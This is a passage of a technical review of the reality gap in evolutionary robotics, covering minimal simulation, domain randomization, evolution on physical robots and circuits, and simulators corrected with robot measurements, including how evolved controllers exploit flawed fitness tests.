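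With 60 successes in 60 trials, we can be 95% confident that this network's success rate in such corridors is at least 95%. But Jakobi reports tests of only one network, so we can't tell how many of the evolved networks would have transferred. He reports no exploit and no noticeable loss of performance, but gives no simulated score to compare with the physical result.

### Telling a triangle from a square under flashing lights

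The second experiment used the gantry robot at the University of Sussex. Motors moved its camera around a small arena as if the camera sat on a wheeled robot. A white triangle and a white square hung on one black wall, and the robot had to go to the triangle.

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had evolved controllers for this task on the physical gantry in 1994. Those controllers succeeded about 80% of the time in suitable lighting, but failed if someone opened the laboratory's blinds during the day. The Sussex researchers later hung up "disco lights", a set of lamps that flashed at different frequencies, and the older controllers failed completely under them.

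Jakobi did not try to simulate the lamps. Brightness in the camera image ranged from 0 to 15, and under the flashing lights the value of any one pixel was almost impossible to predict. However, a pixel showing black wall almost always had a value between 0 and 13, and one showing a white shape had a value of 14 or 15. The base set consisted only of these two ranges and the robot's movement.

How values varied within each range was an implementation aspect. At the start of each trial, the simulator chose one of three patterns. In the first, each pixel changed at random over time, on average every two seconds. In the second, pixels changed only when the robot turned. In the third, all pixels in the same range shared one constant value. Pixels that showed the floor or ceiling could take any value from 0 to 15, so a controller could not use them.

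The gantry was also in poor mechanical condition. Its mirror was warped and slightly misaligned, its drive belts were loose, and its rollers slid instead of rolling. Jakobi varied the camera angle, the corners of the shapes, the robot's momentum and its wheel speeds from trial to trial, rather than measuring and modelling each defect. The ranges were wide enough to include a machine like the real one.

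Jakobi ran into the best-known danger of his method here, which is too much variation. He first used the same kind of network and evolutionary algorithm as the 1994 team, but repeated runs produced no reliable controller. He concluded that those networks could not cope with so much uncertainty and switched to another design. The network he eventually tested took nearly 6,000 generations to evolve, which took 12 hours on a workstation and would have taken about three years on the robot.

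He tested this network 200 times under the flashing lights, and software judged each trial by whether the robot ended up close to the triangle. It succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and in 97 of 100 with it on the left. In one of the five failures, Jakobi was blocking the light while someone polished the rails. In another, the robot drove into a wall for no known reason, and in the other three, it missed the triangle on its first turn and ran out of time. Jakobi does not report a simulated success rate for comparison.

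The 1994 controllers are the closest thing to a comparison group, and Jakobi's network was clearly better. But his network also had a different design and evolved for far longer, about three simulated years compared with 36 hours on the gantry, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the random variation.

### An eight-legged walker without random variation

In *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), Jakobi applied minimal simulation to an eight-legged robot about 30 cm long with sixteen motors. The robot had to walk forwards, turn away from objects that its infrared sensors detected, and back away from anything it bumped into. An accurate simulator would have had to predict what happens when legs collide, push against each other or let the body drag along the ground.

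Jakobi modelled none of this because it doesn't happen when a robot walks well, and his simulator had to match reality only during successful walking. The simulator calculated the speed of each side of the robot by adding up the movements of the four legs on that side, giving a leg less weight the higher it was. This is physically wrong, since a leg in the air cannot push the robot at all. But the best way to gain speed under this rule was to press legs to the ground when they were moving the right way and lift them when they weren't, which real walking also requires. The fitness function also deducted points when the robot was unstable or dragged its belly.

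This defence against exploits differs from the one in the T-maze. Evolution could exploit the false physics, but Jakobi had designed the physics so that exploiting it fully produced a good gait. He found no need to vary the simulator. Small errors made the real gait a little jerkier or faster, which did not matter for the task, and the simulated sensors were so simple that they contained nothing false for a controller to rely on.

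Reliable controllers evolved in almost every run within about 3,500 generations, which took around 14 hours. Jakobi reports that they made the real robot walk and avoid obstacles satisfactorily, but he gives no number of trials and no measurements of the physical gait. The robot had no sensors to record its leg positions, and he thought still pictures would show little. He admits that readers must accept a "bald statement of fact". The walker is much weaker evidence of transfer than the other two robots, and because the simulator did not vary, it is no evidence for the envelope of noise.

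For a time, a programming error applied the penalty for instability more or less at random. Controllers that evolved with the error still worked on the robot, which suggests that the task was forgiving.

### Objections and replies

None of the three experiments had a control group evolved in the same simulator with the variation switched off. For the T-maze, this would have meant fixing the corridor width, the lengths and the sensor settings, and then testing the resulting networks in the same three corridors. We therefore know that controllers evolved with variation can transfer very well, but not how many would have transferred if they had evolved without variation.

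The hypothesis is also hard to refute. If a controller fails on the robot, a defender can always answer that the designer overlooked an implementation aspect or chose too narrow a range. In a draft dated March 1997, Jakobi wrote that reliable controllers were "guaranteed" to meet his two conditions and to cross the reality gap. In the published version, he is more cautious, presenting the hypothesis as a method to judge by its results and warning that the guidelines will not always succeed.

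The designer chooses the base set by hand and can make the simulation vary too much or too little. If the base set is too small or the variation too wide, no reliable controller evolves, as happened at first with the gantry. This wastes computing time, but the designer notices it before testing on the robot. Overlooking an implementation aspect is more dangerous, because a controller that exploits it still gets a high score in simulation. Jakobi concedes that these aspects can be subtle and that finding them is the hardest part of step 2.

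A small base set also prevents evolution from using helpful real-world features that the designer did not think of. Jakobi sees this as an advantage because a controller that cannot use incidental features of one room should depend less on that room.

He answered the worry that the method would not scale up by arguing that a minimal simulation has to be only as complex as the interactions in its base set, even if the robot and its behaviour are much more complex. For example, a long series of lights could mark a Khepera's route through a maze with many junctions. The task would be very hard by the standards of 1997, but the simulator would still need only corridors. He also cited insect research suggesting that complex behaviour often depends on simple interactions with the environment.

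This reply is weakest for legged robots. A designer can list what a Khepera should ignore in a T-maze, but the recipe gives no way to identify what to randomize for a walking robot. A fast gait depends on how the robot's feet grip and slip, so foot contact has to be in the base set, but simulators model it poorly. Small variations around a wrong contact model may not include anything like the real floor. The eight-legged robot avoided this problem because it could walk well without slipping or losing its balance. Jakobi wrote that for many robots the dynamics of successful behaviour may not be obvious in advance, or may not differ enough from the rest to be modelled separately.

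Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis argue that software, rather than the designer, should find a simulator's weak points. They want future simulators to include a confidence estimate with each predicted fitness value, so that the search can avoid behaviours the simulator models badly.

### Domain randomization in robot learning

Random variation between trials became standard practice in robot learning from about 2016, under the name domain randomization. Researchers train a policy (the field's usual word for a controller) in many randomly varied versions of a simulator. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the aim as making the real world fall within the range of conditions seen in training.

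*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) dates the first successes of domain randomization to 2016–2018. Sadeghi and Levine trained a drone to navigate by camera without using any real images. Tobin and colleagues located real objects with a network trained only on randomized synthetic images. OpenAI transferred skills from simulation to a robot hand in 2018. Later systems that used it include four-legged walkers and, in 2023, a drone that raced at the level of human champions.

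The method combines Jakobi's second and third steps, usually without separating them. With random textures and lighting, a policy learns to ignore the look of the simulator, as in step 2. It learns to tolerate errors in the physics, as in step 3, when masses, friction and delays are also randomized. Setting the ranges also remains difficult. Automatic domain randomization, which OpenAI researchers used in 2019 to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, widens the ranges gradually as the policy succeeds. This addresses the problem Jakobi had with the gantry, where too much variation from the start prevented any reliable controller from evolving.

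Domain randomization is now routine. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* counts it among the most widely used ways of overcoming the gap, and *World Models* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, calls it the most established way to handle differences in visual appearance. *M3imic* (2026), a typical recent example, trains a single policy to control a robot's whole body. During training, the friction coefficient varies from 0.1 to 1.6, the robot's centre of mass shifts by up to 10 cm, and random pushes change its speed by up to 0.5 m/s.

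Some recent work includes the control group that Jakobi's experiments lacked, though not always on a real robot. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated four-rotor drone had to balance a pole. One policy trained with fixed physical parameters, and the other trained with mass, inertia and motor response times that changed by up to 10% every ten episodes. The randomized policy averaged a slightly lower reward in training, 398 against 428. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomized physics, it averaged 643 against 440, or 46% more.

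This is good evidence that randomization helps when conditions vary in ways that training covered. The test varied the physics in simulation, so it could not show whether the real drone differs from the simulated one in some other way.

### Errors outside the randomized range

Recent sources differ on how much randomization covers. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* states that randomization can reduce every kind of reality gap. According to *Physical AI*, a narrow range may miss the real conditions, and a very broad one wastes the policy's capacity. It also states that neither covers contact effects that the simulator does not model, or errors in how the robot carries out commands. *M3imic*, however, lists unmodelled contacts among the problems that its randomization helps with.

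Both views of contact can be partly right. A robot that has practised recovering from random pushes may stay upright after an unexpected collision, but that practice does not teach it to use contact that the simulator never produces, such as a grip on a soft object that deforms.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this limit. Torque is the turning force at a joint. The paper shows that randomizing a simulator's parameters is equivalent to adding a disturbance to the torques at the robot's joints. The equations of the simulator fix the form of this disturbance, and the random parameters only select one member of the resulting family. If the family is *F* and the torque error between the simulator and the real robot is τ, successful transfer through randomization requires

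τ ∈ *F*.

If the real error is outside *F*, drawing more random parameters does not help. The paper names several effects in real joints that simplified motor models cannot reproduce. One is Stribeck friction, which decreases as a joint starts to move and then increases again at higher speeds. If a simulator models friction as a constant plus an amount that grows with speed, randomizing both terms never produces the initial drop. A policy that works in every version of that simulator could still move jerkily on the real robot. The paper proposes adding disturbances directly to the joint torques, so that the torques no longer have to follow the simulator's equations.

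Theoretical guarantees are still limited. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* cites a proof that training uniformly across *N* candidate simulators keeps the sim-to-real gap below a bound, but the bound grows as *N*³ log *N*. Going from 10 candidates to 20 makes it about ten times looser. The actual gap may be much smaller, but a loose bound gives a designer little assurance. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of a cart that balances a pole, adds that all such bounds known to its authors require at least a finite set of possible actions, whereas most robot motors accept a continuous range of commands.

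Even a very small simulation error can make a policy break a safety limit. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which every simulated version is arbitrarily close to reality, yet the trained policy is unsafe on the real system. The following numbers are invented to fit that case. A robot can choose a fast action or a slow, safe one. The fast action earns more reward, but with probability *p* it leads to a damaged state that adds a penalty of one unit at every later step. If each step's penalty counts 90% as much as the one before, the expected penalty is 9*p*. Let the safety limit on this expected penalty be 4.6, and let *p* vary between 0.49 and 0.51 in simulation. The fast action's expected penalty is then at most 4.59, so training always selects it. If the real value of *p* is 0.52, the expected penalty is 4.68 and the policy breaks the limit.

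No simulated trial would reveal this, because the fast action is within the limit in every version. A stricter limit during training would rule out that action, but the designer would need to know how far the real robot might lie outside the simulated range. *Physical AI* therefore recommends testing transfer directly on the robot and reporting errors in sensing, physics and motor response separately.

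## Evolution carried out on physical hardware

Random variation in a simulator protects a controller only against the simulator errors that the designer thought to include. Some researchers avoided this problem by testing every candidate on the physical robot, where no controller can exploit errors in simulated physics. But physical trials are slow, and selection can still favour a controller that works only in one laboratory or one that earns a high score without doing the task.

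### A Khepera that evolved for 65 hours

In *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, Floreano and Mondada (1994) evolved a neural network entirely on a real Khepera robot. They thought most robots then were too fragile for this, because evolution requires the robot to run continuously for hours or weeks and the first generations mostly crash. The Khepera, however, had run for weeks, driving into walls much of the time.

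The robot drove in a loop-shaped corridor 8 to 12 cm wide. A hanging cable connected it to a workstation, which ran the networks and bred the next generation. After each motor command, the workstation calculated

Φ = *V*(1 − √Δ*v*)(1 − *i*),

where *V* is the average rotation speed of the two wheels, whatever their direction, Δ*v* is the difference between their signed speeds, and *i* is the reading of the most active infrared sensor. All three lie between 0 and 1, so the formula rewards speed, straight movement and distance from walls. Because the terms multiply, a robot that does very badly on one of them scores close to zero.

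Floreano explains in *Reducing Human Design and Increasing Adaptability in Evolutionary Robotics* why the fitness function needs every term. Without *V*, a robot could get the maximum score by standing still far from a wall. Without the second term, it could spin on the spot, and without the third, it could drive straight ahead until it crashed. These behaviours exploit a badly chosen fitness function, so evolving on a real robot instead of in a simulator would not prevent them.

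Physical evaluation also limits what researchers can reward. Floreano notes that a simulator can reward exploration by counting the new places a robot visits. A real robot cannot determine its location without an added positioning system. The 1994 formula avoids this problem by using only wheel speeds and sensor readings.

Each of the 80 controllers in a generation ran for 80 motor actions of 300 milliseconds, or 24 seconds. The robot then moved at random for five seconds so that the next controller would not start where the last one had got stuck. At 29 seconds per controller, a generation took about 39 minutes, which is the figure Floreano and Mondada report. A run of 100 generations took 65 hours and tested 8,000 controllers.

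In the first generations, the best robots moved straight ahead at about 2 mm/s, and most of the others turned on the spot. By about the 50th generation, the best ones drove smoothly around the whole loop without touching the walls. After that, only their speed improved. It levelled off at 48 mm/s, although the motors could reach 80 mm/s, and was no higher by generation 200.

Floreano and Mondada attribute this limit to the 300 milliseconds between sensor updates. At full speed the robot would travel 24 mm between updates, and the 55 mm wide robot had only 25 mm to spare in the narrowest passages. All the best robots also drove with the six-sensor side in front, although the round body could move equally well in either direction. Robots that drove backwards tended to get stuck on obstacles they could not detect.

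Some of the best controllers also worked on other Kheperas, in full sunlight, in rooms with different lamps, and among objects of different colours and textures. The robot avoided every object, though Floreano and Mondada do not report the number of trials. They compared the evolved controllers with a simple hand-designed one, which stopped when sensors on both sides were equally active. The evolved networks did not get stuck this way because their motor commands also depended on previous commands. The experiment included no controllers evolved in simulation, so it does not show how much evolving on hardware improved the results.

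### Vision on the Sussex gantry

The Sussex group turned to physical evolution to avoid simulating vision. In *Artificial Evolution*, Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997) accepted that controllers evolved in careful simulations could transfer well to simple robots, but they expected even low-resolution vision to make a simulator hard to build and slow to run. Their gantry robot let them use a real camera instead. Jakobi later tried to improve on its controllers.

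Evolution shaped both the neural network and its view of the world. The genotype specified the position and size of three circular patches in the camera image, and the network received only the average brightness of each patch. The researchers started with copies of one random network that they had picked because it did something vaguely interesting, and then made the task harder in stages:

| Task | Generations needed |
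|---|---|
| Approach a wall covered in white paper | Fewer than 10 |
| Approach a much narrower white target | 6 more, starting from generation 12 of the first task |
| Approach a triangle and ignore a rectangle | About 15 more |

Each of the 30 controllers in a generation had four trials of about 25 seconds from different starting directions or positions. In the first two tasks, a controller's fitness was the worst of its four scores, so one lucky start could not make a poor controller look good. A generation took about an hour and a half, of which the trials filled at most 50 minutes. Returning the robot to its starting positions presumably took most of the rest. The whole sequence took roughly two days.

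The final controller used only two of its three patches. The robot turned while both were equally bright and drove straight when they differed, so it headed for the sloping edge of the triangle. This worked from many starting positions and with the shapes in different places. However, the robot was responding to a sloping edge rather than to a triangle, and it might well have approached a tilted rectangle too.

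Real hardware supplied some useful variation automatically. Individual pixel values fluctuated by up to 13% even when the robot stood still, and the controllers evolved to tolerate this. But the researchers had screened the gantry from most changes in daylight, which may be why its controllers failed with the blinds open. A physical experiment exposes controllers only to the conditions that occur during the run.

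### A quadruped that changes its leg lengths

Evolution on physical hardware is harder with legged robots because they fall over. In *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018) nevertheless evolved a legged robot's gait together with part of its body.

One four-legged robot weighs 5.5 kg. Small motors can lengthen the upper segment of each leg by 25 mm and the lower segment by 95 mm, so the robot can change its body between trials without anyone rebuilding it. Evolution set eight gait parameters and two leg lengths. The algorithm looked for a range of gaits that offered different compromises between speed and stability, rather than combining the two into one score.

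In each evaluation, the robot walked up to 1.5 m forwards and then back, with a limit of 15 seconds each way. An evaluation took at most about a minute, including the time to adjust and reposition the legs. Nygaard and colleagues ran evolution three times at each of two supply voltages, with eight generations of eight robots per run, or 192 evaluations per voltage. The lower voltage reduced the speed and torque of the joints by about 20%, roughly as a draining battery might.

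The fastest gaits reached about 9 m/min (15 cm/s) at full voltage and just over 6 m/min at the lower voltage. Evolution also favoured shorter legs at the lower voltage, averaging 35% of the available extension instead of 50%. This makes mechanical sense, since a shorter leg gives more force but less speed.

On a later day, the team took five gaits that had evolved at full voltage and tested each ten more times at both voltages.

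| Speed during evolution (m/min) | Average on retesting at full voltage | Average at lower voltage | Change due to lower voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 | −1.9% |
| 2.76 | 2.80 | 2.62 | −6.5% |
| 5.56 | 5.54 | 4.54 | −18.0% |
| 7.31 | 7.15 | 4.60 | −35.7% |
| 8.78 | 8.96 | 5.59 | −37.6% |

At full voltage, every gait came within about 3% of its original speed. Lucky measurements therefore contributed very little to these scores, even though each came from a single evaluation. By contrast, the best simulated QuadraTot gaits lost over 40% of their speed on the real robot.

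But lowering the voltage slowed the fastest gait by almost as much as that reality gap had. The faster gaits were affected most, apparently because they became unstable and the robot stumbled. A gait evolved on hardware fits the hardware as it was during evolution, and motors change as they heat up and wear. Nygaard and colleagues suggest choosing a more stable gait if the robot will work in unfamiliar conditions.

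Evolving again at the lower voltage raised the top speed modestly, from 5.6 m/min for the best of the five retested gaits to just over 6 m/min. The team did not retest the newly evolved gaits in the same way, which weakens the case for adapting the robot to its new condition.

### A circuit that depended on its own chip

The clearest evidence that evolution can exploit real physics comes from electronic circuits, which researchers can test much faster than robots. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells and connections software can reconfigure. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other.

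The task was hard because the circuit had no clock and no external components for measuring time. It had only 100 cells, each of which responds within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds. Each genotype was a string of 1,800 bits that configured the cells directly. The equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and calculated

*F* = |*k*₁*S*₁ − *k*₂*S*₁₀| / 10,

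where *S*₁ and *S*₁₀ are the circuit's output voltages added up over all the 1 kHz bursts and all the 10 kHz bursts.

The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ differ by less than 1%, but the difference was essential. It corrected for the measuring electronics, which responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. Without this correction, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output received a small positive score, and evolution could not get past these useless circuits.

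With a population of 50, evolution removed the last visible errors after about 4,100 generations. Thompson let it continue to generation 5,000, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks. He then fixed the outputs of individual cells at constant values to find out which ones the circuit needed. It needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of those had no connected path to the output, yet fixing one of them severely damaged the circuit's performance.

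Thompson suggested that the isolated cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. In a simulator that modelled the chip as digital logic, these cells would have had no effect. The circuit also kept time in a way that standard digital design does not allow. Bird and Layzell, who later worked on evolved circuits, suggest that it may have used stray capacitance, the small amount of charge that wires and components store unintentionally.

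At about 31 °C, the temperature at which it had evolved, the circuit gave a steady high output for every frequency tested above 4.5 kHz and a steady low output for those below 1.6 kHz. The chip's temperature had varied by about 5 °C in either direction during evolution, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Outside it, the circuit made small errors: at 43 °C, the output for the 10 kHz tone occasionally dropped for a moment, and at 23.5 °C, the output for the 1 kHz tone briefly rose.

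Thompson also loaded the final population into a different area of the same chip. The best circuit from the original area lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same type.

These losses are modest compared with a robot that barely moves after transfer, but they show that a behaviour can depend on one individual piece of hardware. The coupling between cells was real, unlike a flaw in a simulator, but another chip might not have exactly the same coupling.

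### Circuits that picked up radio signals

Some circuits evolved by Layzell earned high scores without doing their task. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes his attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own. He used ten transistors on a board of programmable switches, without the capacitors that normally set an oscillator's timing.

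Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, producing an oscillation within 1% of the target frequency. Even these circuits depended on particular components. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by up to 30%. The simulated circuit did not oscillate when the simulation included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the physical circuit.

Other circuits had high fitness but produced only a weak signal with a rapidly changing frequency. They were apparently amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, connected through an open switch with an extremely high resistance. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

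Two features of the fitness test allowed this. Transistors hardly ever start oscillating by chance, so Layzell had to reward any strong output, even noise, to give evolution a starting point. The equipment also measured each circuit for only 2 milliseconds, short enough for a radio signal picked up by the circuit to look steady. A longer measurement would probably have shown that the signal was unsteady, but it would also have slowed every evaluation.

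Bird and Layzell do not report testing the circuits in another room. If their explanation is right, the circuits would have had nothing to amplify in a room without computers or similar equipment. Thompson's circuit distinguished the two tones, though it lost some performance when conditions changed, whereas the radio circuits never did what their designer wanted, even on the original board.

Other circuits depended on equipment that nobody considered part of the experiment. In earlier work, some were grounded through the oscilloscope that measured them, and stopped working when Layzell unplugged it. Some oscillators worked until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They worked again after Layzell reloaded them, whether or not the iron was on, but not if he set the switches in a different order. They apparently depended on an electrical charge left behind by setting the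 switches in the original order.

Bird and Layzell think the radio also shows an advantage of physical evolution. Evolution produced a new kind of sensor that nobody had specified, which they consider practically impossible in a simulator because a simulator contains only the interactions its builder put in. Access to unplanned interactions also makes exploits harder to anticipate. A designer can list the parts of a simulator, but not everything in a laboratory that might influence a circuit, such as soldering irons and computers.

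### Varying the physical conditions

Thompson proposed a remedy much like Jakobi's variation between trials, but using real differences instead of simulated ones. He planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and run at different supply voltages. A circuit that relied on a peculiarity of one chip would do badly on the others. Since the chips could work in parallel, the extra tests would not slow evolution.

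The existing circuit gave some reason for optimism, because it already tolerated the range of temperatures that occurred during its evolution. The gantry controllers had likewise evolved to tolerate flickering pixels. Thompson did not promise success, since no set of chips can cover every combination of conditions. His plan also would not have prevented the radio circuits from evolving if all the chips had been in the same room as the computers.

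The equivalent for robots would be to test every gait on several robots and floors and at several battery levels, which would cost far more than adding chips. Such tests would be useful because nominally similar robots can differ greatly, as the two QuadraTots showed, but the same differences make scores from different machines hard to compare.

### What 60,000 evaluations would cost

The times reported for physical experiments show how long a search as large as the simulated one for QuadraTot would take on one machine running day and night:

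| Experiment | Time per evaluation | Evaluations actually made | Time for 60,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | 5 seconds | About 250,000 | 3.5 days |
| Khepera | 29 seconds | 8,000 per run | 20 days |
| Quadruped with adjustable legs | Up to 60 seconds | 192 per voltage | Up to 42 days |
| Sussex gantry | About 3 minutes | About 1,000 | 125 days |

The quadruped could not practically run day and night, because a person had to step in every one to five minutes when it fell or approached the edge of the test area. Running continuously for 42 days would require 12,000 to 60,000 interventions. With someone present for eight hours a day, the search would take 125 working days. Nygaard and colleagues do not count worn or broken parts, but they note that heat and gear wear can weaken the motors. In such a long run, a gait tested near the end might score worse than an identical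 one tested at the start.

Researchers therefore limit the search. Nygaard and colleagues could manage with 192 evaluations because a hand-written program coordinated the legs, leaving only ten parameters to evolve. They also capped the theoretical walking speed at 10 m/min because attempting unrealistic speeds might have damaged the robot. Their robot has a more flexible low-level controller, but they used it only in simulation because finding a stable gait with it took too many evaluations.

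A small search is also less likely to find an exploit. If one candidate in 1,000 were an exploit, as in the earlier illustration, a random search of 192 candidates would include at least one about 17% of the time, while a search of 250,000 would almost certainly include many. The difference in search size may partly explain why the striking examples come from circuits. It cannot be the whole explanation, because evolution could also vary much more in a circuit than in a gait program with ten settings.

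Newer hardware can shorten the time between trials. *RAPID* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot gripper with fingers, fingertips and sensors that a person can swap without tools, and software that detects each new part automatically. Preparing a new configuration takes an estimated 5 seconds, compared with about 8 minutes when someone has to undo screws, edit settings and restart the system.

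The hundredfold improvement applies only to preparation. If every configuration also needed a 60-second trial, the number of tests per hour would rise from about 7 to 55, an eightfold gain. Testing 60,000 different grippers would still take 45 days of continuous work, with a person changing the parts each time. The improvement is also measured against a slower version of the same system, not another laboratory's equipment.

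RAPID is a tool for comparing grippers and sensors, and Yin and colleagues did not use it for evolution. The quadruped's motorized legs can be adjusted without anyone changing parts, but only in length. According to Yin and colleagues, researchers who design robot bodies and controllers together still work almost exclusively in simulation because repeated physical testing is too expensive.

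## Simulators that are corrected with measurements from the robot

Testing every candidate on a physical robot is too slow for a long search, but researchers can use a small number of physical trials to correct the simulator. Evolution then continues in the corrected simulator, and researchers only occasionally run the best candidate on the robot.

Lipson, Bongard and colleagues (2006) describe the basic loop in *Evolutionary Robotics for Legged Machines*. Researchers evolve a controller in a rough simulator and run the best one once on the robot. If it fails the task, they search for a modified simulator that reproduces, with the same controller, the sensor data that the first simulator failed to predict. They then evolve a new controller in the modified simulator and test it on the robot, repeating the process until a controller does the task. Lipson and colleagues say the loop greatly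 reduces the number of physical trials but does not necessarily save computing time.

The designer of a minimal simulation has to anticipate the simulator's errors. When a simulator is corrected with measurements from the robot, a failed transfer can reveal an error that nobody anticipated, provided the simulator has a setting that can correct it.

### Anytime learning

Grefenstette and Ramsey, two of the naval researchers who had advised erring on the side of more noise, proposed an early form of this loop in 1992 and called it anytime learning. As Sofge and colleagues describe it, the simulator runs continuously on the robot itself. Evolution searches in the simulator for better control rules while the robot works with the ones it has. The system gradually adjusts the simulator's parameters to match reality more closely. When evolution finds rules that are very likely to improve the robot's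 performance, the robot switches to them. The robot can therefore adapt to modelling errors, a changing environment, or changes in its own sensors and motors.

Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests*, object that anytime learning leaves out the hardest step, which is inferring a change that the robot cannot measure directly. In Grefenstette and Ramsey's example, a predator robot chases a prey robot whose speed may change. The predator can measure the new speed with its sensors and enter it into the simulator. A robot that has lost part of a leg usually has no sensor for that, so it has to infer the cause from the changed effects of its movements. According to Bongard and Lipson, Grefenstette and Ramsey mentioned in 1992 that their system could include such indirect sensing, but did not explain how.

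### Evolving simulators and tests together

Bongard and Lipson's own method, the estimation-exploration algorithm, evolves two populations. One consists of candidate simulators and the other of tests to run on the robot. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Evolve a test, such as a sequence of motor commands. A test's fitness is the amount by which the best candidate simulators disagree about its result.
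2. Run the winning test once on the robot and record the sensor readings.
3. Evolve the candidate simulators. Each one runs every test performed so far, and its fitness depends on how closely its output matches the robot's recorded output. All tests count equally.
4. Return to step 1 with the best candidates, unless a simulator is accurate enough, a test has produced the desired behaviour, or the budget of physical trials has run out.

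The first test is random because there are no candidate simulators to compare yet. Later, the candidates have to stay different from one another, because identical simulators predict the same result for every test. In one application, Bongard and Lipson kept them different by evolving them in groups that never mixed.

Populations that evolve against each other can repeatedly lose and rediscover the same abilities. The robot's recorded data prevent this because they do not change, and every candidate simulator has to explain all of them. A one-sided set of tests can still favour simulators that fit the data but are becoming less accurate overall. Bongard and Lipson expect this to be temporary, since such simulators tend to make conflicting predictions, which leads to new tests. A test can also be so difficult that all candidates do equally badly on it, leaving no basis for selecting among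 them. In later work, they set such tests aside until the candidates had improved enough to explain them.

### An example with three simulators and two tests

The numbers in this example are invented. A four-legged robot lies flat on the floor and can push down with one leg at a time, while a sensor measures how far its body tilts. Three candidate simulators fit all earlier data equally well but assign different lengths to the right hind leg.

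| Candidate | Right hind leg | Predicted tilt when the left front leg pushes | Predicted tilt when the right hind leg pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full length | 15° | 16° |
| B | Half length | 16° | 9° |
| C | Almost gone | 17° | 2° |

The algorithm can measure disagreement by the variance of the predictions. For the front-leg test, the mean is 16° and the variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. For the hind-leg test, the mean is 9° and the variance is (49 + 0 + 49)/3 = 32.7, which is 49 times as large. The algorithm therefore runs the hind-leg test.

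Suppose the robot tilts by 8°. Candidate A's prediction is off by 8°, B's by 1° and C's by 6°, so B becomes the main parent of the next generation. Some of its offspring will have a slightly shorter leg and match the measurement even better. The front-leg test would have been of little use for choosing between the candidates, because a sensor error of one or two degrees would have hidden their differences.

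Disagreement among the candidates reveals only errors that they do not share. For example, if the floor is soft under the left front leg, the real robot might tilt by only 8° in the front-leg test, while all three candidates assume a hard floor and predict about 16°. Because they nearly agree, the algorithm is unlikely to choose this test, and the error stays in the simulator. Bongard and Lipson recommend a final check that could find it. The experimenter runs a new test and compares the result with the simulator's prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the new data go back into step 3.

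They measured the benefit of choosing tests on a problem without robots. The algorithm had to work out the rules of a hidden machine that accepted or rejected strings of ten binary digits. For 21 of 30 such machines, it found a perfect model with significantly fewer tests when it chose strings on which its candidate models disagreed than when it chose strings at random, and for the other nine there was no significant difference. When it chose strings by disagreement, about 200 of the 1,024 possible strings were often enough. When it tested random strings one at a time, it needed more computation than a search that had all 1,024 answers from the start. The advantage therefore came from choosing informative tests rather than from alternating between testing and modelling.

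### A simulated robot in place of a real one

Bongard and Lipson then applied the method to a four-legged robot, but the "real" robot was another simulation. It differed from the default simulator in the masses of its nine body parts and the delays of its eight sensors, and the algorithm had to infer these 17 numbers.

For this problem, the team changed step 1 to select controllers for the distance the robot walked instead of for disagreement between simulators. They assumed that each new search would produce a different gait and so provide new information anyway.

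They also had to change how they compared sensor readings. Two almost identical legged robots soon fall out of sync, so comparing their readings moment by moment can make a nearly correct simulator look as bad as a wrong one. The team used a measure based on rolling averages instead.

They ran the algorithm 50 times, with 20 tests on the target robot in each run. At first, the target robot walked about half as far as the simulator predicted. After about five tests, the difference was no longer statistically significant. In one run they examined closely, both robots hopped about 6.5 metres with the final controller. This was less than the original simulator had predicted for its own best gait, probably because the corrected simulator included the robot's extra weight. Transfer therefore improved partly because the correction lowered an inflated simulated score.

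For comparison, Bongard and Lipson evolved controllers directly on the target robot. After 600 evaluations, the best ones travelled 5.3 metres on average. Controllers from the estimation-exploration algorithm travelled about as far after 20 tests.

In the corrected simulators, most sensor delays were accurate, but the masses were often wrong. A delay directly affects the sensor's readings, while the mass of a body part affects them only indirectly. Some delays are also hard to detect. If a heavy leg always drags along the ground, the reading of its touch sensor never changes, so a delay makes no visible difference. Lipson and colleagues conclude that evolved simulators capture well only the aspects of the world that matter for the task. This is enough for transfer, but it means a simulator fitted for one task may be wrong for another.

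Bongard and Lipson also gave the target robot 13 different problems, including broken joints, failed sensors and a sloping floor. After ten tests per problem, the robot's performance had improved significantly in ten of the 13 cases. When the robot had lost a lower leg, evolving directly on it took about 1,500 evaluations to reach half the distance that the algorithm achieved with ten tests. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Mahdavi and Bentley, in which a damaged physical robot needed 400 trials and nearly seven hours to recover 72% of its original function.

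The comparison with Mahdavi and Bentley favours the simulated experiments, because the target in those experiments ran on the same physics software as the candidate simulators. It therefore had none of the unmodelled friction or bending of a real machine.

### A robot that inferred its own body

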